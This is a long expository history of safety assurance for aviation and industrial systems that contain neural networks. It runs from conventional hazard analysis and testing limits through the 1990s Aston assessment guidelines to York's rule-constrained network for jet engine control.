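# How safety assurance for AI-based systems has developed, from the 1980s to 2026

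## What safety assurance requires and why learned components do not fit it

Safety assurance is the work of producing evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers do it for aircraft, railways, cars, medical devices and industrial plant, and an independent assessor or government regulator usually has to accept the result before the system enters service. The details differ between industries, but the central tenet of the conventional approach is that the developer must know how the system works, how it could cause harm and what prevents that harm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this near-complete understanding.

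Developers increasingly want to put learned components into such systems. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects obstacles in a camera image. Nobody writes down the rules the network uses to tell an obstacle from a shadow, and this conflicts with conventional assurance at a few specific points. The easiest way to find those points is to follow a single hazard through the conventional process.

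### From a hazard to a requirement

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The example here is a hazard of the S18, an imaginary airliner for 300 to 350 passengers that the standards body SAE uses to teach its methods. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes the airliner's brakes in detail. When the pilot presses a pedal, a sensor turns the pedal's position into an electrical signal. A computer then calculates a command for each of the eight braked wheels, and a valve for each wheel lets through the corresponding hydraulic pressure.

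In a hazard analysis, engineers ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or acted when it shouldn't. For example, all the brakes might come on during take-off without anyone touching a pedal. How dangerous this is depends on the aircraft's speed. Pilots calculate a speed called V1, above which they must continue the take-off because too little runway remains to stop. If the brakes come on above V1, the aircraft may be unable either to fly or to stop in time.

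The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often a failure may occur according to its severity. The table gives the limits from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), along with the design assurance level normally assigned to each severity class in aviation.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
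| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The S18's safety requirement is therefore that, after V1, braking of all wheels without a command shall be "extremely improbable", the regulator's term for the bottom row. Even at one failure per billion flight hours, the risk adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that this rate leaves a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

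The letters in the last column are integrity levels. An integrity level sets how much rigour a function needs, according to the harm its failure could cause. Industrial plant has safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest) and cars have automotive ones (ASIL A to D, with D the strictest). The levels exist because software fails through programming mistakes, which are present from the start and cause a failure only when a particular input triggers them. Engineers cannot measure a failure rate for these mistakes as they can for a valve that wears out. The FAA notes that engineers could find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. A complex system has too many states for that, so developers apply more planning, review and checking as the possible harm grows.

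### Design and the V-shaped lifecycle

The FAA does not allow designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a brake computer that could lock all eight wheels by itself is unacceptable. In the S18, a monitor checks the computer. If the monitor marks the computer invalid, a shutoff valve cuts the hydraulic pressure that the computer's commands depend on. A second hydraulic circuit then takes over, in which the pedals work the valves mechanically. This protection adds a hazard, because a shutoff valve that closes at the wrong time disables the normal brakes. A separate requirement therefore limits the loss of all braking during landing, and the second circuit and a reserve of stored pressure help meet it.

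Engineers check such a design with a fault tree, which has the hazard at the top and the combinations of failures that could cause it below. If the hazard requires two independent failures at once, they multiply the probabilities. Suppose the monitor could be broken without anyone noticing for one thousandth of the time. The computer must then issue the false command no more than about once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

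The quality of the analysis depends on the people who do it and the model they use. Bozzano and colleagues rebuilt five versions of the brake design in software that generates fault trees automatically, and found that a known flaw affected more of the versions than SAE's worked example had reported. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* uses a version of the same brake example to make a more basic criticism. It argues that in systems with a lot of software, the standard method can miss flawed requirements and harmful interactions between parts.

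Engineers commonly draw the order of this work as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's functions to the requirements for the brake system, then to those for the computer and its monitor, and finally to the program code. The right arm runs back up through tests, each of which checks against the document at the same level on the left. Programmers test the monitor's code against the monitor's requirements. Engineers then test the assembled system against the brake requirements on a laboratory rig with real valves, and test the aircraft in runway trials. If someone discovers a hazard partway through, the engineers return to an earlier stage on the left arm and work down again from there.

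Bloomfield and Rushby describe the logic beneath the V. Developers must first validate the requirements, which means showing that a system meeting them would be safe in its real surroundings. Three checks follow:

- **Intent:** the detailed specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- **Correctness:** the finished implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification.
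- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that no requirement called for does no unacceptable harm. A program that needs only sines and cosines, for example, may bring a whole mathematical library with it.

### The safety case

By the end of a project, the developer has thousands of pages of analyses and test results. A safety case uses them as evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Many developers draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. Civil aircraft certification has traditionally relied on compliance with published objectives, without one explicit safety case, but the brake hazard can still illustrate the notation. GSN's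 four most common boxes could read as follows.

| Box | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Uncommanded braking of all wheels after V1 is extremely improbable |
| Context | Rounded box | The terms on which the claim holds | "Extremely improbable" means about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a claim to smaller claims | Argument over every cause that the hazard analysis identified |
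| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Fault tree for uncommanded braking |

Arrows join the boxes, but the notation does not allow an arrow directly from a strategy to a piece of evidence. At least one smaller goal must stand between them, here perhaps "False commands from the brake computer reach the wheels less than once in 10⁹ hours". An oval marked A contains an assumption that the argument leaves unsupported. The standard's example is the large assumption that engineers have identified all credible hazards. The working group warns that drawing an argument does not make it true, but the drawing lets a sceptical reader see which step to attack.

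### Why testing alone is not enough

A developer can show that a system meets a modest failure-rate target without all this apparatus, by running the system for a long time and counting the failures. Testing against a target of 10⁻⁹ this way would take too long to be practical.

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is exp(−pt). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than p needs a test so long that a system with rate p would survive it only 5% of the time:

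exp(−pt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

For p = 10⁻⁹, the test must run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need 340 years. The same formula gives the number of miles a driverless car must drive to show that it is safe.

The result depends little on which school of statistics is used. Littlewood and Strigini assumed no prior knowledge and calculated the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours. That chance is t₀/(t₀ + t), so a billion hours without failure would give only an even chance of surviving a billion more.

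Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not help either. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, tried this with published data on six programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed that the early trend of improvement would continue, and estimated how long testers would wait for the last fault to appear before the program met a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Having several teams write the same program and voting on the versions' outputs also gives disappointing results, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others, so the versions fail together.

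Cheap computing has since made very large simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this when they returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but they kept their main conclusion. They pointed out that such tests raise doubts about whether the simulator, and the program that decides whether each answer was right, can be trusted.

Yet regulators do certify airliners, and airliners are very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the confidence that testing alone cannot provide comes from the work on the V model. If this work justifies 95% confidence that the system contains no dangerous fault, then n hours of failure-free testing support the expectation of about 10n more, ten times what the tests alone would support. A new aircraft type also begins with few aircraft in service, so they accumulate hours slowly at first. Confidence for the first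 100,000 hours needs only about 10,000 hours of testing, and each year of operation provides evidence for the next.

This is the best available account of why the conventional approach works, but the 95% is a judgement. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that users of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished product. At the strictest levels, assurance relies mostly on process evidence (how a component was made), and nobody has measured how much confidence that evidence justifies. Process evidence is credible because engineers can read the design and explain why it should work.

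### The assumptions that a learned component breaks

Much of that explanation is missing for a learned component. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, lists the difficulties. They concern what the developer can show about a trained model. They do not include randomness, because a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs.

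Conventional assurance assumes that someone has written down the intended behaviour. The S18's monitor has requirements precise enough to program from. An engineer can write that an obstacle detector shall detect obstacles on the runway with a required accuracy. At the next level down the V, the engineer would have to state which patterns of pixels count as an obstacle, which nobody can do. The training examples replace the missing requirements, so any gap in the data becomes a gap in the specification that no reviewer can find by reading the specification.

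Traceability fails for a related reason. In conventional software, a reviewer can start from the requirement to close the shutoff valve and find the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code. The reviewer can also start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves. A neural network consists of a short, ordinary program and a long list of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The program is easy to trace, but it is the same whether the network detects obstacles or recognises handwriting. The weights determine which of these the network does, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The innocuity check fails too, because a reviewer cannot identify which part of the network no requirement calls for.

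Structural coverage is the third part of safety assurance that does not fit learned components. It measures how much of a program's structure the tests have exercised. For example, the brake software might contain the instruction "if the speed is above 80 knots and no pedal is pressed, hold the valves shut". If every test stays below 80 knots, the action never runs, and the coverage tool reports it as untested. Either the testers have forgotten a case, or the code does something that is not in the requirements. For the most critical aviation software, the tests must also show that each condition in such a decision can change the outcome by itself.

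A neural network has almost no such decisions. Each of its artificial neurons multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The program does this for every neuron, in the same order, whatever the input. One image therefore runs every line of code and exercises every neuron to some degree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, this means a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Some networks contain a simple decision, because a common fixed function replaces negative sums with zero. But all the neurons can share that piece of code, so an image that gives some of them positive sums and others negative ones covers both outcomes. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would also reach 100% coverage.

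Tests of a learned component still count as product evidence, which is evidence about how the finished component behaves. They show how it performed on the inputs the testers chose. By themselves, they cannot show generalisation (how well the model performs on inputs it did not see in training) or robustness (how far its output stays correct when an input is disturbed or unusual). Aviation regulators have begun to revise the V to include evidence of both.

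Learned components may also increase the amount of testing required. The tenfold gain that Bloomfield and Rushby describe depends on strong prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and they warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for it. Without that confidence, a developer has only the basic formula. For a target of one failure in 1,000 hours, the formula requires 3,000 failure-free hours, about four months, under conditions that match those the system is designed for (its operating domain). For one failure in 100,000 hours, it requires 34 years, or four months with a hundred copies. For stricter targets, testing soon becomes impractical, and the developer needs either other evidence about the learned component or a design that does not rely on it for safety.

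## Lloyd's Register and the first assessments of neural networks, 1986–2002

Nuclear plants began using AI in the 1980s but did not rely on it for safety. The programs were expert systems, which apply written rules rather than learning from data. Engineers gathered the rules from specialists and operating procedures. A rule might read "if coolant pressure is falling and the relief valve is open, suspect a leak through the valve".

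The industry wanted expert systems because operators made mistakes. In *Nuclear power and the electronics revolution* (1985), Konstantinov, Joosten and Neboyan cited the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as confirmation that human error was a principal factor in possible accidents. New computer displays were meant to help, but they eventually gave operators more detail than they could handle. An expert system could sort through that detail and suggest a diagnosis. Bernard and Washio, in a survey that Uhrig cites, identified 287 expert systems for the electric power industry, about half of them in the United States.

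*Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) reports on a meeting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held in Vienna in October 1988. The participants ruled out giving an expert system a role superior to a human's and did not expect the technology to change the proven approaches to nuclear safety. A few rule-based programs controlled a process directly, but the other applications advised a person.

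That human decision kept the assurance burden low. Bad advice could cause harm only if the operator acted on it and the plant's automatic protection then failed to intervene. Suppose the program gives a dangerous recommendation once in 100 uses, and the operator fails to spot one in ten of these. The operator then takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 uses, and the protection system, which has its own safety argument, can still intervene. But this calculation holds only if the operator can judge the advice independently. An operator with two minutes and dozens of alarms may have no other basis for a decision. In a later report, *Use of Computers to Enhance Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis and Operator Response* (1998), the IAEA urged care over human factors as well as over verification and validation.

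Reviewers could also read an expert system's rules. *Expert systems and nuclear safety* describes programs that tracked an operator's progress through a procedure. Their rules came from the paper version of that procedure, so a reviewer could compare the two. A neural network has no such rules. One speaker at the Vienna meeting offered "preliminary comments and reflections" on using neural networks in nuclear plants, but nobody yet had an accepted way to assess them.

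### The project at Aston University

Lloyd's Register, which has certified ships since 1760, also assesses safety-related software for industry. In the mid-1990s it commissioned Aston University, in Birmingham, to develop a method for assessing neural networks. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, gives the commercial reasons. Lloyd's Register expected a new market and wanted to be first in it, but could be liable if a system failed under conditions it had been certified for.

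Nabney, Paven and colleagues presented the first results in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (1997), at a computer safety conference in York. They limited the work to two common types of network, used either to sort inputs into classes or to predict a quantity, and estimated that this covered 70–80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control. They left networks that directly control a machine for later, because these raise the further question of whether the machine remains stable.

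Nabney and colleagues treated a neural network as a form of statistical pattern recognition, similar to fitting a line through points on a graph. In their example of a marine engine, a conventional programmer works out the physics and turns the equations into code, while a network developer collects measurements from a real engine and adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the relationships in them. Because nobody can review the weights like source code, they concluded that any assessment of the network had to be statistical. They thought this might be an advantage, since safety cases often set a limit on the probability of failure.

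They compared the program that trains and runs the network to a compiler, which turns a programmer's source code into machine code. The training data corresponds to the source code, and the weights to the machine code. Assessors could check the program by conventional methods, and it was much smaller than most compilers. It was harder to assess the data and what the developers had done with it.

### What the assessors had to check

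The guidelines combined process evidence with product evidence, because Nabney and colleagues considered neither sufficient alone. Developers had to define the problem and a measure of success at the start. They had to keep the data under the same control as other project documents, since it had become part of the program. The data also had to represent the problem well, but there were few objective tests for this.

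Fischer (1997) continued the project in a second thesis, also titled *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, and looked for better checks on data. One check concerned problems in which the same input has two correct outputs. For instance, a robot arm can often reach a point with its elbow up or down. A network that learns from both kinds of example by minimising the average squared error will tend to output an angle halfway between them, which may miss the point, and more data of the same kind will not fix this.

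The usual training procedure changes a network's weights step by step to reduce the error, and it can stop at a poor solution from which every small change increases the error. Developers therefore had to train from several random starting points and record the random numbers so that an assessor could repeat the runs. They also had to train simple models for comparison. A complex network can fit the noise in its training examples and then do badly on new ones, so performance on separate data was the decisive test.

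### Novelty detection

Because testing gives little evidence of how a network will behave on inputs unlike those tested, Nabney and colleagues recommended that safety-critical systems check for unfamiliar inputs during operation, using a method that Christopher Bishop had proposed in 1994. The developer estimates the density of the training inputs across the input space and sets a minimum. During operation, the system calculates the density at each new input and rejects those where it is below the minimum.

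Suppose a network predicts an engine's temperature from its load, and the training data contains six loads: 20, 22, 24, 70, 72 and 74% of full power. A simple way to estimate density is to place a bell-shaped bump over each training point and add up their heights:

score(x) = Σ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²)

Here xᵢ is a training load and h sets the width of the bumps. Dividing the score by a constant would give a proper probability density but would not affect the comparison. With h = 5, the three distant points add almost nothing to the score for a load of 23%, which is 0.84 + 0.98 + 0.98 = 2.80. The lowest score at any training point is 2.65. If the developer sets the minimum at a tenth of that, about 0.26, the results are as follows.

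| New load | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.80 | Accept |
| 32% | 0.47 | Accept |
| 47% | 0.00006 | Reject |
| 90% | 0.008 | Reject |

A check on the minimum and maximum training loads would have accepted a load of 47%, although the training data contained nothing near it. Nabney and colleagues therefore defined extrapolation by low data density rather than by whether a point lies outside the training range.

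The result depends heavily on the developer's choices. If h is 15, the score at 47% rises to about 1.5 and the detector accepts the load. Real systems also have many inputs, and Fischer warned that estimates with one bump per training point often become impractical as the number of inputs grows. He concentrated on mixture models, which use far fewer bumps. Even a perfect detector would show only whether an input is familiar. The network can still be wrong about a familiar input, and the system needs a safe response when the detector rejects an input.

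### Error bars

A network normally outputs a single number, such as 90 °C, with no indication of how far off it might be. An error bar adds a range of likely values. One common calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the noise from the scatter of the measured temperatures around the network's predictions.
2. Estimate how far the weights could change while still fitting the training data about equally well, and how much the prediction would change as a result.
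3. Add the two variances: σ² = σ²(noise) + σ²(weights).

If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 °C and uncertainty in the weights contributes 1 °C at a familiar load, the total standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2 °C. At an unfamiliar load, many sets of weights fit the data but give different predictions. If this uncertainty contributes 6 °C, the total rises to √45, or about 6.7 °C. These error bars are therefore related to data density, and a wide one can also serve as a warning that the input is unfamiliar.

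Error bars seemed usable as evidence in a safety case, and Fischer included a chapter on them and on failure rates. Suppose that the engine suffers damage at 100 °C and the network predicts 90 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true temperature exceeds 100 °C is about 2.3%. At a prediction of 75 °C, the same calculation gives about 3 in 10 million. That second figure, which looks low enough for a demanding safety target, comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve at errors far larger than any in the developer's data.

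### The two trials

Assessors from Lloyd's Register took part in trials of the guidelines on two real projects. One was Questar, developed by Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, which used a neural network to analyse recordings of brain activity from patients with suspected sleep disorders. A specialist needed about an hour to mark up one night's sleep in 30-second steps. Questar took ten seconds and gave a wakefulness score for every second of sleep. Clinicians used these scores to help diagnose patients.

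The assessors praised the testing, which included 7,200 samples and trials under clinical conditions. But the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project and had not asked clinicians how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Nobody knew how a different type of recorder would affect the results. The system tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness and had no novelty detector to flag such data. The developers had built error bars, but these did not generalise well to new data.

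The second trial involved an early prototype for a car engine. Engine computers look up ignition timing and fuel injection in tables that engineers fill in through laborious experiments, and estimate the values in between. Aston was working with a manufacturer to replace this estimation with a network. The team had explored error bars thoroughly but had assumed, without checking, that the noise followed a bell curve of constant width. It had also not ranked its objectives, although performance, emissions and fuel economy conflict.

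Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to verify a methodically developed network about as effectively as conventional software. The trials provide only modest support for this, because one system advised clinicians and the other was a prototype that Aston had helped to build. The trials showed that trained assessors could find specific, correctable faults in a neural network project, but did not establish what integrity level a network could meet, which the team listed as further work.

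### Industrial use and IEC 61508

In 2001 Paulo Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related neural networks for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cite his review as an extensive account of the field, whose typical uses were in medicine, industrial process control and defence. They add that these networks had been restricted to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a larger one. The expert systems of the 1980s had also been limited to advisory roles.

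The industrial standard IEC 61508 appeared to discourage going further. Its software part rates design techniques for each safety integrity level, and the table shows three of the ratings from IEC (1997).

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
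| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" after recording the reasons in the safety plan and agreeing them with the assessor.

The entry on artificial intelligence is also narrower than it looks. IEC (2000), the standard's guide to techniques, describes AI programs that predict and correct faults while a system is running, using rules that engineers might derive from the specification. One of the entry's two references is a textbook on expert systems. The entry does not address a network that learns from data to estimate an engine's temperature. Engineers have nevertheless taken it to apply to AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, cites the 2010 edition as not recommending AI above SIL 1.

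The safety bag was more useful to developers of neural networks. It is a separate computer, built to a different specification. It checks only that the main computer's actions are safe, not that they are correct. Later runtime monitors for learned components use the same principle.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guidance document from 2024, finally addressed the gap. According to Standards Australia's list of its contents, it includes an annex on which of the 2010 techniques apply to AI. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the document, Ladkin (2024) still called the verification of machine-learned subsystems in safety-critical applications an open question.

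### Test performance and safety arguments

Morgan and Austin, at the University of York, doubted that better statistics would be enough. In *Safety critical neural networks* (1995), they argued that developers had no unambiguous way to specify a network's task. They expected existing verification methods to fail on the ill-defined problems people used networks for, and suggested that more complete testing might be necessary.

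Kurd and Kelly objected to relying on test performance at all, and cited the Aston work. They accepted that error bars could help with uncertain outputs, but argued that the network remained a black box whose overall behaviour nobody could determine. Its score on a test set was an average, while a safety argument has to address particular hazards. For example, two networks that warn of engine overheating could each be correct in 9,900 of 10,000 tests. If the first network's errors were all false alarms and the second's were all missed cases of overheating at high load, only the second would leave the engine unprotected.

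The size of the test set also limits what the results can show. Even if Questar had made no mistakes on its 7,200 samples, and the samples had been independent and representative, the results would have supported an error rate of no more than about 1 in 2,400 with 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable in an aid to diagnosis, but a critical control function needs a far lower one.

The objection is somewhat unfair to the Aston guidelines, which also covered the development process and the monitoring of inputs in service. The assessors had criticised Questar's developers for not finding out which mistakes mattered most. But the guidelines gave assessors no way to trace a hazard to the part of the network that might cause it, or to show that the network would never produce a particular dangerous output. Kurd and Kelly wanted arguments based on analysis as well as tests, and they accepted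 that getting them might require developers to restrict what a network could learn.

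## The University of York's constrained neural network, 2002–2007

By 2002 Zeshan Kurd, a doctoral student at the University of York, was working on this problem with Tim Kelly, whose thesis had set out how to build safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. The Aston guidelines described how assessors should judge the networks that developers brought to them. Kurd and Kelly instead began by writing down the safety argument that a neural network would have to support, and then designed a network to fit it.

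### The four criteria

The top goal of the argument that Kurd and Kelly published in 2003 is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. They added that developers should use a network only where conventional software could not offer the same advantages. Four criteria support the top goal, and they apply to most types of network because they describe the network's behaviour.

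The network must map its function correctly, meaning that it gives the intended output for each input. It could map only part of the function correctly if the developer had found and controlled every hazard in that part. Kurd and Kelly thought the evidence should come from analysing the network's structure, down to individual neurons and weights. This would be easier if the designer chose a structure in which each parameter had a meaning. Varying the inputs and recording how the output responds is simpler, but they considered it insufficient because the network remains a black box. In a later version of the argument, they changed "correctly" to "safely", which tied the criterion to hazards.

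The network's behaviour must also remain predictable and repeatable as it learns. A network that keeps learning in service can forget what it learned earlier, because each new training example changes weights that earlier examples also depend on. An engine controller that has adapted to a month of hot weather, for instance, might respond badly on the first cold morning. As evidence, the developer could show that hazard analysis had identified limits on the network's behaviour and that learning could not break them.

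Another criterion covers faults in the inputs. Kurd and Kelly defined a fault as an input outside the specified set, such as an impossible reading from a broken sensor. The network must either detect and suppress the fault or keep both its output and its weights safe. The weights matter because a network that learns from a bad reading may keep making mistakes after the sensor recovers. One possible solution was a "gating" network that accepts data only from a validated region, much like Aston's novelty detector. Kurd and Kelly made this criterion optional because it depends on the application.

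Lastly, the network must not produce a hazardous output, whatever the input. A developer could use fixed bounds on the output or a separate monitor for this, without needing to understand the network's inner workings. A fixed bound can stop a controller from demanding 120% of the maximum fuel flow, but it cannot stop it from demanding 80% when that is the wrong amount.

### The case for product evidence

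Kurd and Kelly wanted this argument to rest mainly on product evidence. An earlier set of certification requirements for neural networks had dealt largely with matters such as team management and coding methods, and Kurd and Kelly objected that nobody had explained how these made the network's behaviour safer.

In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, a York report for NASA, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) illustrated this with DO-178B, the standard for airborne software. A team could write the program that runs a neural network to the standard's strictest level and still have no evidence about what the network has learned or what the aircraft will do. Alexander and colleagues concluded that safety arguments for adaptive systems should rest primarily on product evidence, with process evidence in a supporting role, for example to show that the search for hazards was thorough.

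They also hoped that training itself could generate product evidence. One of them had seen a proposal for an aircraft fuel gauge based on neural networks. Its developers planned to compare the network's estimates with the actual quantity of fuel and control the learning statistically to put an upper bound on the error. This plan is closer to the Aston approach than to the analysis of structure that Kurd and Kelly had called for.

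### A network made of rules

An ordinary neural network spreads its function across all its weights, which makes that analysis very hard. Kurd and Kelly therefore used a type of network called a fuzzy self-organising map. In a plain self-organising map, each neuron stores a typical input. Training adjusts these stored inputs until they cover the data, and the neuron nearest to a new input responds to it. In the fuzzy version, each neuron is a rule with an "if" part and a "then" part. The "if" part covers a region with soft edges, so several rules can apply to the same input to different degrees, and the network blends their outputs.

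*Exploiting Safety Constraints in Fuzzy Self-organising Maps for Safety Critical Applications* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2004) added limits derived from hazard analysis. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) gave the fullest account of the resulting network, called the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN).

The inlet guide vanes of a jet engine make a convenient example. These adjustable blades direct air into the compressor, and their best angle depends on how fast the engine is turning. Chipperfield, Bica and Fleming (2002), in *Fuzzy Scheduling Control of a Gas Turbine Aero-Engine*, describe the conventional schedule for the Rolls-Royce Spey, an engine with civil and military uses. The vanes rest against one stop below 78% of full speed and against the other above 91%. Between those speeds they move in proportion. If 0% stands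 for the first stop and 100% for the second, three rules reproduce the schedule:

- If the speed is low, set the vanes to 0%.
- If the speed is medium, set the vanes to 50%.
- If the speed is high, set the vanes to 100%.

The "medium" rule applies fully at a speed of 84.5%, halfway between 78% and 91%, and fades to nothing at either end. At a speed of 85.8% it has a weight of (91 − 85.8)/6.5 = 0.8. The "high" rule has the remaining 0.2, and the network calculates:

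vane position = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60%

Chipperfield and colleagues note that a straight-line schedule may not be the best one. Suppose that training on engine data would raise the output of the "medium" rule from 50% to 68%, which would move the vanes to 74.4% at the same speed. Suppose also that the engineers' hazard analysis has found the rule safe only with an output between 40% and 60%, so they attach these limits to it. Training can then raise the output only to 60%, and the vanes move to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68%.

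If the other two rules stay fixed, the engineers can work out in advance everything that learning could do.

| Engine speed | Original vane position | Range that learning can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0% | 0% |
| 81.25% | 25% | 20–30% |
| 84.5% | 50% | 40–60% |
| 85.8% | 60% | 52–68% |
| 91% | 100% | 100% |

The same calculation works at any other speed, including untested speeds, because the output is always a weighted average of the rules' outputs. Testing an ordinary network could not give that assurance, however many tests were run.

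The "if" parts of the rules also need limits. If learning narrowed the rules until none applied at 88%, the network would have no output at that point. If learning made the boundaries between rules sharp, the vanes would jump from one position to another as the engine crossed a boundary. Kurd and Kelly counted both among the failures that the developer had to rule out.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

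The limits are only as good as the hazard analysis behind them. Developers usually choose a neural network because they do not know the full function in advance, so part of the hazard analysis has to wait until training has found it. Kurd and Kelly therefore drew their lifecycle as a W instead of a V. It is unrelated to the W-shaped process that aviation regulators adopted later. The top of the W is the level of readable rules and the bottom is the level of neural learning. The work goes down and up twice:

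1. Experts write down what they know as rules, which may be incomplete or wrong. Engineers examine how each rule could lead to a hazard, and add rules to prevent particular hazards.
2. An algorithm converts the rules into a network. A first period of training refines them and can add new ones.
3. Between rounds of this training, the engineers extract the rules and check them. They can correct a rule by hand or choose new training examples for an area that the rules cover badly.
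4. Once the rules are good enough, the engineers work out how each one could change without causing a hazard, and set its limits.
5. A second period of training adjusts the rules within those limits but cannot add any. It can continue after the system enters service.
6. The engineers can extract the rules again at any time, to see what the network has learned or to maintain it.

In the guide vane example, the first period of training might add a fourth rule for speeds around 88%. A reviewer could read the new rule and ask whether it brings the compressor too close to instability, though answering that requires enough knowledge of engines. This links a hazard to a part of the network, which the Aston guidelines did not do.

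### The gas-turbine study

In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied the network and its lifecycle to jet engine control. An adaptive controller can compensate for engine wear, and Kurd and Kelly also expected it to be more cost-efficient than conventional approaches.

Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, a later paper that looks back on this work, discuss three hazards in such an engine:

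- **Surge** is a violent disturbance of the airflow through the engine. It can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine, and the danger is greatest when the pilot demands high thrust. Engineers keep the engine a certain distance from the conditions that cause it. For the Spey, Chipperfield and colleagues set this surge margin at 6.6%.
- **Blade overheating** can make the turbine blades fail. Chipperfield and colleagues set a turbine temperature limit of 1,540 °C.
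- **Overspeed** means that a shaft turns faster than its design allows, which can break the parts attached to it.

The three hazards interact with each other and with performance. More fuel gives more thrust, for example, but it also heats the blades.

The 2005 study tested the network in a computer model of an engine and reported results that illustrated its benefits and safety. This is evidence that engineers could carry out the lifecycle on a realistic problem, but it is weaker evidence about a real engine, because a hazard missing from the model cannot appear in the results. The larger claim, that the network was fit for highly critical roles, depends on the engineers having found all the hazards and set limits that prevent them, and on the program enforcing those limits. Simple mathematics then shows that the output stays within the limits, but not that the engineers chose the right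 ones.

Even so, the argument addressed hazards that a search for good performance could miss. Chipperfield and colleagues had also replaced the Spey's schedules with 18 fuzzy rules, but they tuned them with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate designs and repeatedly combines and alters the best. It scored each candidate on thrust, response time, temperature and surge margin, including at five representative engine speeds. Kurd and colleagues objected that good scores gave little or no assurance against hazards such as a sudden jump in the output.

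### What the constraints cost

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly recognised that developers could restrict a network so much that it no longer performed well. Their example was to let the network learn during development but not in service. The safety argument then stays valid because the network no longer changes, but it also cannot adapt to a worn engine. They described this trade-off in general terms and did not measure it.

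The SCANN was meant as a compromise that could keep learning within its limits. In the guide vane example, the data pointed to an output of 68%, but the rule capped it at 60%. The network cannot tell whether the data came from a worn engine that needed the higher setting, in which case the limit reduced performance somewhat, or from a faulty sensor, in which case the limit may have prevented a surge.

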